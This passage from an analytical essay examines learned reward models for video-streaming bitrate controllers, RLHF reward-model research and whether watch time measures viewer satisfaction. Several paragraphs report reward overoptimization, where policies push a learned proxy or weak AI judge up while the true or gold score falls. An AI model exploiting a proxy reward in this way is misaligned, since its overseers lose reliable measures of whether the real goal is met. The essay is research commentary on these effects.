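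Anyone who copied the linear model's equation and printed weights would reward a controller for stalling. The equation subtracts stall time multiplied by a weight, which the paper gives as −0.215, so each second of stall adds 0.215 points. According to the paper's text, though, the linear model's score falls steadily as stalls grow. The printed numbers are most likely the trained network's raw weights, which should be added rather than subtracted. The weights then make sense: a second of stall subtracts 0.215 points, a rise in quality adds 0.13 per unit and a fall subtracts 1.37.

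### A better predictor and a worse reward

The neural model scored 75% in the pairwise test, compared with 67% for the linear model, but it did worse when used alone as a reward. Huang and colleagues tried both models with two kinds of optimiser on recordings of American broadband. A planner that maximised the neural model's score stalled 11.47% of the time, almost twice as much as the same planner with the linear model. A policy that learned from the neural model alone stalled 4.1% of the time and scored 21.17% lower than one that learned from the linear model.

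Plots of the two models' scores suggest why. With VMAF held at 10, a nearly unwatchable picture, the neural model sometimes gave higher scores to sessions with longer stalls. At a VMAF of 80, its scores also rose at stalls of around 0.8 seconds. The SQoE-IV sessions came from five working controllers, so the neural model probably had few training examples that combined a terrible picture with long stalls.

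Huang and colleagues graded all these policies with the neural model itself, and the policy trained on that model scored lower than one trained on something else. This is not Goodhart's law, in which the proxy rises while the outcome falls, because training failed to raise even the proxy. The result shows that this reward was hard to optimise, but not whether viewers would have liked the sessions that maximise it.

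A reward can be hard to optimise if it is wrong about the sessions produced early in training. An untrained policy picks versions almost at random, so many of its sessions are terrible. If longer stalls raise the score in those sessions, each update moves the policy towards longer stalls, and it may never produce the sessions that the network scores highly and accurately. The network gave its highest score to a perfect picture without stalls, so an ideal optimiser on a fast connection would still have learned to deliver one.

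The planner tries every sequence of versions, so it cannot get stuck in this way, and its failure needs a different explanation. It relies on forecasts of download times, and with a bumpy reward, a small error in the predicted stall can change which sequence looks best.

### Starting with the simpler model

Jade's remedy is to use both models. Training begins mostly with the linear one, which is less accurate but gets the direction right everywhere, and gives the neural one more weight as the policy becomes more certain of its choices:

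$$r = \omega\, r_{\text{linear}} + (1 - \omega)\, r_{\text{neural}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{H}{\log 6}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice among the six versions, averaged over a session. If the policy gives every version the same probability, $\omega$ is 1 and the linear model gets all the weight. If it gives one version a 90% chance and the others 2% each, $\omega$ is 0.27. Huang and colleagues set a target entropy of 0.1, which gives the linear model about 6% of the weight.

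A policy can become certain of a bad choice, so its certainty is an imperfect guide to whether the neural model can be trusted. Still, training on the mixture scored about 25% higher in tests than training on one model alone. Jade also uses certainty to choose network recordings for training, favouring those on which the policy is still uncertain. Most of these averaged 1 to 3 Mbps, where choosing among the six versions is hardest.

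Huang and colleagues also compared Jade with a fine-tuning method used in training ChatGPT. The method improves an existing policy instead of training one from scratch. Jade scored 18% higher and had a stall ratio about 13% lower.

### How much did Jade gain?

On recordings of Norwegian mobile networks, Jade outperformed the other controllers by 22.56 to 38.13% according to the paper's results section, but by 8.09 to 38.13% according to its abstract. The introduction gives 8.09% as Jade's lead over Comyco, but the results section gives that lead as 22.56% and reports 8.09% as Comyco's lead over the remaining controllers.

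These percentages mean little, because this score's zero point is as arbitrary as those of the earlier formulas. The order of the controllers is more informative, but it comes from the neural model that Jade was trained on, and most of the other controllers were maximising something else.

On faster American connections, Jade scored 36% higher than RobustMPC and 80% higher than Fugu, but only 1.86 to 2.53% higher than BBA, BOLA and a simple rate-based controller. Those much simpler controllers also beat the planners, so a large part of Jade's lead over the planners reflects how poorly they did on this score.

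The comparison with RobustMPC is also odd because Huang and colleagues describe the differences in picture quality, stalling and smoothness as slight, yet the scores are 36% apart. They conclude that the timing of stalls and quality changes matters and that a linear formula misses it. Rating studies support that idea. But the gap could also arise if the learned network's score changes sharply with small differences between sessions, even when viewers would find those sessions much the same. No viewers watched these sessions, as all of Jade's tests took place in a simulator. The only human evidence is the original ratings, from about 32 people per session.

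### Why accuracy is not enough

Research on language models has found that an accurate reward model can also be a poor teacher if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to produce. Training then gets almost no signal about how to improve the policy, even if the tiny differences in score rank the answers perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. This bound doubles when the variance of the scores falls to an eighth of its previous value.

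An experiment tested this by using a large reward model as the true reward and training several less accurate models to imitate it. It also included a perfectly accurate model with low variance, made by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. A policy trained on the squeezed scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answers correctly.

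After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.51 with the model's accuracy on a standard set of answers. Razin and colleagues caution that the negative correlation depends on which models they compared, and that accuracy matters more in longer training, when a flawed reward can start to do harm.

Jade's reward sloped in the wrong direction rather than being flat, so another result from the same experiment fits it better. One reward model ranked 76% of pairs correctly on the standard answers but only 59% on answers from the policy it was about to train, and training with it worked poorly. Jade's 75% has the same weakness, because it was measured on sessions from existing controllers, not from a half-trained policy.

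How much accuracy matters also depends on the optimiser. The simplest one, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always best for this method, because it uses only the order of the scores. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-$n$ results, while reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model derive from the same base model.

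Accuracy still matters. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Frick and colleagues in which accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of training better than the other measures tested.

### Measuring how far a learned reward can be pushed

The easiest way to find out whether a learned reward rises while the outcome gets worse is to use a second, better judge whose scores the policy isn't trained to maximise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, did this for language models. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, called the "gold" score, first rose and then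 fell.

For best-of-$n$, a simple curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. That sixtyfold increase in $n$ raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

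Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy.

Later work shows how slowly more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

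$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed, or $d^2$ in the notation above. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Over that range, the formula fitted the peak gold scores closely. Jade's 5.8 million pairs should not be read as 5.8 million independent comparisons, because they all come from 1,350 sessions.

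The same rise and fall occurs with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions. The reward came from a weaker AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a stronger judge graded the model every 20 steps on a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers climbed steadily to 72%.

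Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so no single shortcut always earned points. On science questions, the score from the strong judge still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

An imperfect reward does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so maximising it does no harm. The overall success rate can also rise while one specific kind of failure becomes more common, as *CriticHack* (2026) describes in robots trained on learned visual rewards. A controller could likewise please most viewers while stalling more for those with slow connections.

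Short tests can lead researchers to choose the wrong reward. Wang and colleagues changed how many points a reward model gave for features such as headings and lists, and predicted the effects of each change before training. Over the first 30 steps, their predicted ranking of the changes closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the order of the changes had reversed, although the order of three ordinary upgrades to the reward model stayed the same.

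### Later controllers that learn from ratings

Some streaming controllers described as learning from preferences use no human preferences. *User Preference-Based Dynamic Optimization of Quality of Experience for Adaptive Video* (2025) trains a reward network on pairs of simulated sessions, but software labels each pair by comparing the sessions' total rewards or a weighted sum of picture quality and stall time. The network can therefore only learn to imitate a formula. In other work, Luo and colleagues train a policy much as developers train language models, first by having it imitate an expert and then by fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning, but they still judge the result by the hand-weighted formula.

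Q+ is closer to Jade and shares two authors with it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues designed it to learn a separate reward for each viewer (*Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming*, 2025). After a session, the viewer rates a few videos, the system updates that person's reward model, and the controller trains on the updated model. As in Jade, the reward model learns which of two sessions the person preferred, but it also learns which of two preferences was stronger.

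The case for personal rewards looks strong on the SQoE-IV ratings. The personal models put 89% of pairs in the same order as the rater. Jade's linear model managed 71%, hardly better than the 70% for Pensieve's hand-weighted formula. (Pensieve's figure is higher than the 61% in Jade's paper, probably because the two papers select pairs and treat ties differently.)

Jiang and colleagues also fixed the flaw in Jade's neural model. They restricted the signs of the network's weights so that a longer stall can never raise the score, whatever the picture quality, and raising every chunk's quality by the same amount can never lower the score. The network can still learn how a person feels about fluctuations, where tastes differ.

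Jiang and colleagues removed four parts of the system in turn. Removing this restriction barely changed how well the network predicted which session a rater preferred, but it made the controller's policy much worse, more so than removing any of the other three parts. Two reward models can therefore predict raters' preferences equally well and still lead a controller to learn very different policies.

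The test favoured the restriction, however. Jiang and colleagues had simulated viewers, rather than people, rate the new sessions. They simulated each of eight SQoE-IV raters by fitting their own restricted network to all of that person's ratings, so the simulated viewers could never prefer a longer stall. Real viewers presumably don't either, but they may differ from the network in ways that would not show up in this test. With these simulated viewers, Q+ overtook all the other controllers after three sessions with five ratings each.

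In the same experiment, controllers trained on a reward learned from a few ratings and were scored by a model fitted to all of them, which is the closest thing in streaming to the gold-score tests on language models. A version of Pensieve trained on the learned rewards began ahead of Q+, then got steadily worse as rated by the simulated viewers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Pensieve's learning method, which they consider less robust to an imperfect reward. Their main results do not show how Pensieve scored on the learned reward itself, so it may have exploited the reward's errors or, like the policy trained on Jade's neural model, failed to maximise it.

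## Can the weights be set by what viewers do?

Instead of asking viewers for ratings, a platform with millions of them can test new controller settings on a random share and see whether those viewers watch for longer. Facebook, Kuaishou and Amazon have published live trials of this kind, though only Kuaishou reports using viewers' behaviour to choose the settings.

### Facebook's search for a reward

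Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, describe ABRL, a controller for videos on Facebook's website. Two of them had built Pensieve two years earlier, and ABRL also learns in a simulator. Its reward for a chunk with bitrate $b$ and stall time $d$ is

$$r = w_b\, b^{v_b} - w_d\, d^{v_d} + w_c\,\mathbb{1}(d > 0)$$

The last term adds $w_c$ whenever the chunk causes a stall, however short, so $w_c$ must be negative to work as a penalty. Pensieve's formulas count only stalled seconds, whereas this one also counts interruptions. The exponents let the value of bitrate level off and the harm of a stall grow faster or slower than its length. The formula has no smoothness penalty.

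Mao and colleagues could not fix the weights in advance, because Facebook had no exchange rate between bitrate and stalls. It wanted a controller that beat the existing one on bitrate, stall time and number of stalls all at once. They therefore searched for the weights $w$ (including the exponents) whose trained policy did best on

$$\max_w\ q(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{l(w)}{l_s} \le C$$

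Here $q$ is the policy's average video quality on test recordings, $l$ is its stall rate and $l_s$ is the existing controller's stall rate. Video quality was the objective and stalling was the constraint. In the reported search, a policy's stall rate could be up to 5% higher than the existing controller's, so $C$ was 1.05.

Every evaluation of $q$ and $l$ means training a policy from scratch, which rules out trying thousands of combinations. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer:

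1. Train policies with 64 random sets of weights and measure their quality and stalling.
2. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts the results of untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Pick a new batch of weights with a high expected gain in quality, marking down those that will probably break the stall limit.
4. Train policies with the new weights, update the model and repeat.

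Within three rounds, the search could improve quality only by increasing stalling. Suppose one policy raises quality by 4% and stalling by 8%, another raises quality by 3% and stalling by 4%, and a third raises quality by 1.5% and cuts stalling by 2%. The search would reject the first and favor the second, although only the third beats the existing controller on both measures. Mao and colleagues chose the final compromise themselves, taking policies for the live trial from the region with the largest reduction in stalling.

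This search doesn't use viewers' reactions. The simulated sessions end where real people stopped watching, but a simulated viewer never leaves early because of a stall. The method replaces hand-picked weights with hand-picked limits on delivery measures. The limits are easier for a company to agree on, but they provide no new information about what people like.

The live trial lasted a week and covered more than 30 million sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6%, and the gain was clear on every day of the week. Stalls fell by 0.4%, a change no larger than the noise. On connections slower than 500 kbps, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. These figures all measure delivery. The only viewer outcome is a 0.2% rise in watch time, which the paper mentions in a single sentence without a margin of error, so the rise could be due to chance.

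### One setting per viewer

ABRL uses the same reward for every viewer, even though people differ in how much they mind stalls. In *Adaptive Bitrate with User-level QoE Preference for Video Streaming*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied 90 people and concluded that an average viewer cannot represent them all. Their controller, Ruyi, predicts how each choice of version will affect the separate quality measures and then applies the viewer's own weights, so the weights can change without retraining. In simulation, Ruyi scored up to 65% higher than other controllers on formulas with personal weights, and people in a testbed gave it the highest ratings. Zuo and colleagues report no effect on watch time.

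*Enabling Personalized Video Quality Optimization with VidHoc* describes a system that learned a model of each person from a small number of viewing sessions in a four-month pilot with fifteen people. According to Jia and colleagues, the system learns about new users by interfering with playback, for example by limiting bandwidth. This gives better causal evidence than logs do, but it requires deliberately making the video worse.

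LingXi, a system that Jia and colleagues built at Kuaishou, learns from ordinary viewing. Once a viewer has had two stalls, LingXi tests different settings for that person in simulation. It simulates the rest of the session many times, drawing download speeds from the range seen recently. At each chunk, a neural network estimates the chance that the viewer would leave, based partly on how they reacted to earlier stalls. LingXi uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which settings to try, and keeps the one with the lowest exit rate. The researchers chose exits as the signal because a person's daily watch time varies too much for reasons unrelated to streaming.

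In the live trial, LingXi adjusted $\beta$, a setting in the bitrate controller, rather than a weight in a formula. The controller picks the highest bitrate whose expected download time is below $\beta$ times the buffer. With 10 seconds of buffer and a $\beta$ of 0.8, it accepts downloads expected to take under 8 seconds. LingXi lowers $\beta$ for people who tend to leave after stalls and raises it for people who stay.

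The trial used 8% of Kuaishou's traffic, with about 30 million daily users in the experimental group. Both groups used the old system for five days, and the experimental group used LingXi for the next five. Total watch time rose by 0.146%, with a standard error of 0.043 percentage points, after subtracting the gap between the groups in the first period from the gap in the second. Kuaishou's users average 125.6 minutes a day, so the rise is about 11 seconds a day per user. Bitrate rose by 0.1%, and stall time fell by 1.3% overall and by up to 15% on connections below 2,000 kbps.

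The trial is good evidence that LingXi slightly raised a viewer outcome, but weaker evidence that personal weights helped, because the comparison group had fixed values of $\beta$. LingXi's values varied with connection speed as well as personal tolerance, so a much simpler rule that lowered $\beta$ for everyone on a slow connection might have achieved much of the same gain. The trial did not test such a rule.

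Jia and colleagues also tested fixed weights on simulated viewers who left after a certain number of stalls or seconds of stalling. The share of videos that RobustMPC's viewers finished stayed between 7.3 and 7.6% as the stall weight varied from 1 to 20 and the smoothness weight from 0 to 4. When LingXi adjusted the weights for each viewer, the share was 10.9%. If real viewers behaved this way, searching for one correct stall weight would hardly be worthwhile. But the simulated viewers left only because of stalls, while real viewers mostly leave for other reasons. This helps explain why the large simulated gain came with only 0.146% more watch time in the live trial.

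LingXi also assumes that viewers who wait through stalls do not mind them. One viewer in the paper sat through long stalls, and the system raised $\beta$ to 0.9, which made further stalls more likely. It lowered the value to 0.7 only after the viewer had quit during several short stalls. Some people who wait through a stall do not mind it, but others are annoyed and stay because they want to see the end of the video. A system that learns only from exits will give both groups more stalls.

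### Amazon's trial of steadier pictures

*SODA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect on viewing from a controller with an unusual formula. The formula subtracts points for low picture quality, changes in quality and letting the buffer drift from a target level, but it has no term for stalls. One reason for omitting stalls is a recorded session in which RobustMPC, using the standard formula, kept requesting the highest bitrate and stalled 29 times in 200 seconds. Chen and colleagues say this was the best course under the standard formula, because stalling can score better than changing bitrate.

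Suppose a planner looks five chunks ahead on a steady 4.1 Mbps connection, with one four-second chunk in the buffer. Staying at 4.3 Mbps stalls playback for about 0.2 seconds per chunk, and the five chunks score $21.5 - 4.2 = 17.3$ points under Pensieve's linear formula. Dropping to 2.85 Mbps for the first chunk and then returning to 4.3 Mbps would prevent every stall, but it scores 17.15 because the formula subtracts points for both bitrate changes, so the planner chooses the five stalls. Multiplying the stall weight by 20 would fix this case, but the planner would still accept stalls of up to a hundredth of a second on every chunk. Chen and colleagues likewise remark that heavier penalties shorten such stalls without eliminating them.

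Amazon tested SODA on live streams for more than a week in over ten countries, randomly assigning customers to SODA or to the existing controller. SODA's viewers watched more than 50,000 hours. On set-top boxes, the bitrate changed 88.8% less often and average viewing time rose by 5.91%. Viewing time also rose on smart TVs and in web browsers, where stalling fell by 53%.

The paper presents SODA as a way to reduce switching, but the trial cannot show that less switching kept people watching, because stalling and bitrate improved at the same time. The paper's separate evidence on switching comes from logs of a sports event, where viewers with a switching rate above 20% watched less than a tenth of the stream. Short sessions automatically have high switching rates, which is partly why Dobrian and colleagues had left switching out of their study. The plot of the event logs also leaves out everyone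 who watched more than a quarter of the event.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The 50,000 hours of video (5.7 years) were spread over three kinds of device, while Puffer had a margin of error of nearly 3% on viewing time even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller. The 5.91% gain is also the best of three results. Chen and colleagues report a gain of more than five minutes per session, which holds only for people who would otherwise have watched for about 85 minutes. A true effect larger than Kuaishou's is still plausible, since a live player with a 20-second buffer has more stalls and switches to remove.

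| Study | What determined the settings | Live trial | Change in watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Simulated quality and stalling | One week, over 30 million sessions | +0.2%, no margin given |
| Zuo and colleagues | Each person's stated or measured preferences | None | Not reported |
| Jia and colleagues | Predicted exits of each viewer | Ten days, 8% of traffic | +0.146%, standard error 0.043 |
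| Chen and colleagues | Constants that a service can tune | Over a week, over 50,000 hours | Up to +5.91% |

### Does a gain this week last?

All three live trials were short, but the companies that ran them presumably care whether people are still watching next year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experimenters and researchers, mostly from online platforms, on this problem. Most platforms use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term outcome. A surrogate is useful if changes that raise it also raise the long-term outcome, and a correlation between the two across users does not establish that.

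In an invented example, a platform has two kinds of viewer, busy people and people with plenty of free time. It tests two changes, automatic playback of the next video and a controller that causes fewer stalls. The figures are minutes watched per day.

| | Busy, this week | Busy, in six months | Free, this week | Free, in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Automatic playback | 25 | 19 | 65 | 59 |
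| Fewer stalls | 21 | 21 | 61 | 61 |

In every row, people who watch 40 minutes more this week also watch 40 minutes more in six months. A model fitted to these viewers would predict that each minute gained now is a minute gained later, so it would rank automatic playback first for its five extra minutes. But automatic playback loses a minute in the long run, while the better controller gains one. The prediction fails because the correlation comes from differences in free time, which neither change affects.

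The same mistake happens with real data. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where researchers compared the true long-term effects with observational estimates. The estimates were often biased despite elaborate statistical controls, and some had the wrong sign.

Short-term effects from randomised trials do much better. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalysed tests of personalisation at Netflix, covering 1,098 variants. They predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. Of the variants that looked good enough to launch after two weeks, 79% had a significant benefit after two months, and none had a significant harm. The two-week predictions missed about a third of the variants that proved beneficial.

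Zhang and colleagues also report that the two sets of conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of variants had no significant effect after two months. The 95% is also slightly too high to fit the paper's other figures. The two-week predictions showed no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the two-month results, so the two can have agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.

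Effects sometimes reverse over the long term. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Most of the experimenters thought such reversals were rare, and the typical cases involve content quality, aggressive monetisation or pricing. A better controller is unlike these cases, so a reversal seems unlikely.

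The size of the effect is harder to predict. On social media, the effect of a new ranking on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect of better streaming grew at the same rate and approached its final size exponentially, a one-week trial would detect only about 15% of the final effect. None of the streaming trials ran long enough to check this.

### Learning weights from past trials

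A company that has run many trials can study how the trials' short-term effects relate to their long-term ones. Netflix has done this for changes such as new recommendation algorithms. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix adopted a new proxy, a weighted sum of several measures, based on evidence from 123 past tests, and has since computed it for 257 tests.

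This method has a trap of its own. When a test splits users at random, one group will by chance contain a few more people with free time. That group then watches slightly more both this week and later, even if the change being tested does nothing. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that with $n$ users per test, half in each group, a simple regression across tests gives on average roughly

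$$\text{slope} = \frac{\beta \Lambda + 4\Omega_{SY}/n}{\Lambda + 4\Omega_{SS}/n}$$

Here $\beta$ is the true long-term gain per unit of short-term gain (not the controller setting above), and $\Lambda$ is the variance of the true short-term effects across tests. $\Omega_{SS}$ is the variance of the short-term measure across users, and $\Omega_{SY}$ is its covariance with the long-term measure. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and $\Lambda$ and both chance terms equal 1. The regression then gives 0.6, three times the true value. Running more tests of the same size does not help, but ten times as many users per test would lower the estimate to 0.27. Splitting each test in two and comparing the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other also helps, because chance differences among the same users can no longer affect both measures.

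The same approach could in principle produce weights for a streaming formula. An estimate needs at least as many experiments as there are terms, and the Facebook and Kuaishou trials are just enough for bitrate and stalls. Let $a$ be the percentage gain in watch time from 1% more bitrate, and $b$ the gain from 1% less stalling. If nothing else about delivery mattered,

$$1.6a + 0.4b = 0.2, \qquad 0.10a + 1.29b = 0.146$$

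Both $a$ and $b$ are about 0.1. If the average bitrate is 2 Mbps and the stall ratio is 0.2%, an hour of video has 900 four-second chunks and 7.2 seconds of stalling. One percent more bitrate adds 18 points under the linear formula, and one percent less stalling removes 0.072 seconds of it. For these two changes to be worth the same number of points, the stall weight would have to be about 250 points per second, compared with 4.3 in Pensieve.

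Like the rough guess from Kuaishou's exit rates, this estimate suggests a much heavier stall weight than the usual one, but the number itself is nearly useless because the two services have different viewers and Facebook's figures are uncertain. If Facebook's true gain in watch time was zero, $a$ becomes slightly negative, which would mean that a sharper picture drives viewers away. A useful estimate would need many large trials on one platform, some that mainly changed bitrate and others that mainly changed stalls.

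It would also have to stay within trials of a similar kind. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds a link between being active on day 7 and on day 60, then starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but its link to activity on day 60 no longer holds. Weights estimated from trials of ordinary controllers could fail in the same way once a new controller starts to maximise the score built from them.

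### Is longer viewing better viewing?

Even perfectly estimated weights would only help a controller increase watch time, and people watch for reasons other than enjoyment. They watch from habit or because the next video starts automatically, and Conviva's data on live sport suggested that some leave a stream running in a hidden window. Watch time also depends heavily on what viewers are offered. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations at Netflix increased viewing hours by 0.37% without any change to the controller. This was more than twice the gain from LingXi.

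Usage can rise because a service has got worse. When Bing deliberately showed less relevant search results, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. Conversely, when Facebook stopped sending less relevant notifications, people spent less time on it at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.

A defender of watch time can reply that these examples all change what people see or what prompts them to come back, while a controller changes only how well the video arrives. If two random groups can choose from the same videos and the group with fewer stalls watches for longer, the obvious explanation is that people liked the better delivery. Sharper pictures and fewer pauses seem unlikely to keep people watching something they dislike.

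This reply works well for a film or a football match that someone has chosen. It is weaker for a feed of short videos, where the platform picks what comes next. If the recommendation system learns from how long people watch, a person who leaves a video because of a stall may get different suggestions afterwards. The two groups start with the same content but may later be shown different videos, so part of the change in watch time could come from the feed.

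A stall also gives viewers a moment to stop. Someone who meant to go to bed but has been swiping through videos for an hour may put the phone down when the picture freezes. Removing that stall lengthens the session without making the person happier. An extra 11 seconds a day on Kuaishou could come from many people enjoying themselves slightly more or from a few missing a chance to stop. Puffer's results raise a similar doubt, since the viewers who accounted for Fugu's longer average had already been on the site for over three hours.

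Watch time also misses the annoyance of people who keep watching. A poor picture gives viewers less of a cue to leave than a stall does, so watch time probably reflects a larger share of the harm from stalls than of the harm from poor pictures. Weights fitted to it would then penalise stalls too heavily relative to poor pictures.

The reply is therefore more convincing about the direction of an effect than about its size. If a randomised trial reduces stalls and people watch longer, viewers are unlikely to be worse off on average. But a formula has to specify how much picture quality makes up for a second of stalling, and watch time distorts that comparison even when the content is the same. One check would be to ask a small random sample of viewers in each group for a rating at the end of a session, then see whether the controller with the longer viewing time also gets the better ratings.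 Asking one viewer in a thousand a single question would disrupt very little viewing, and on Kuaishou it would still reach 30,000 people in a group of 30 million.
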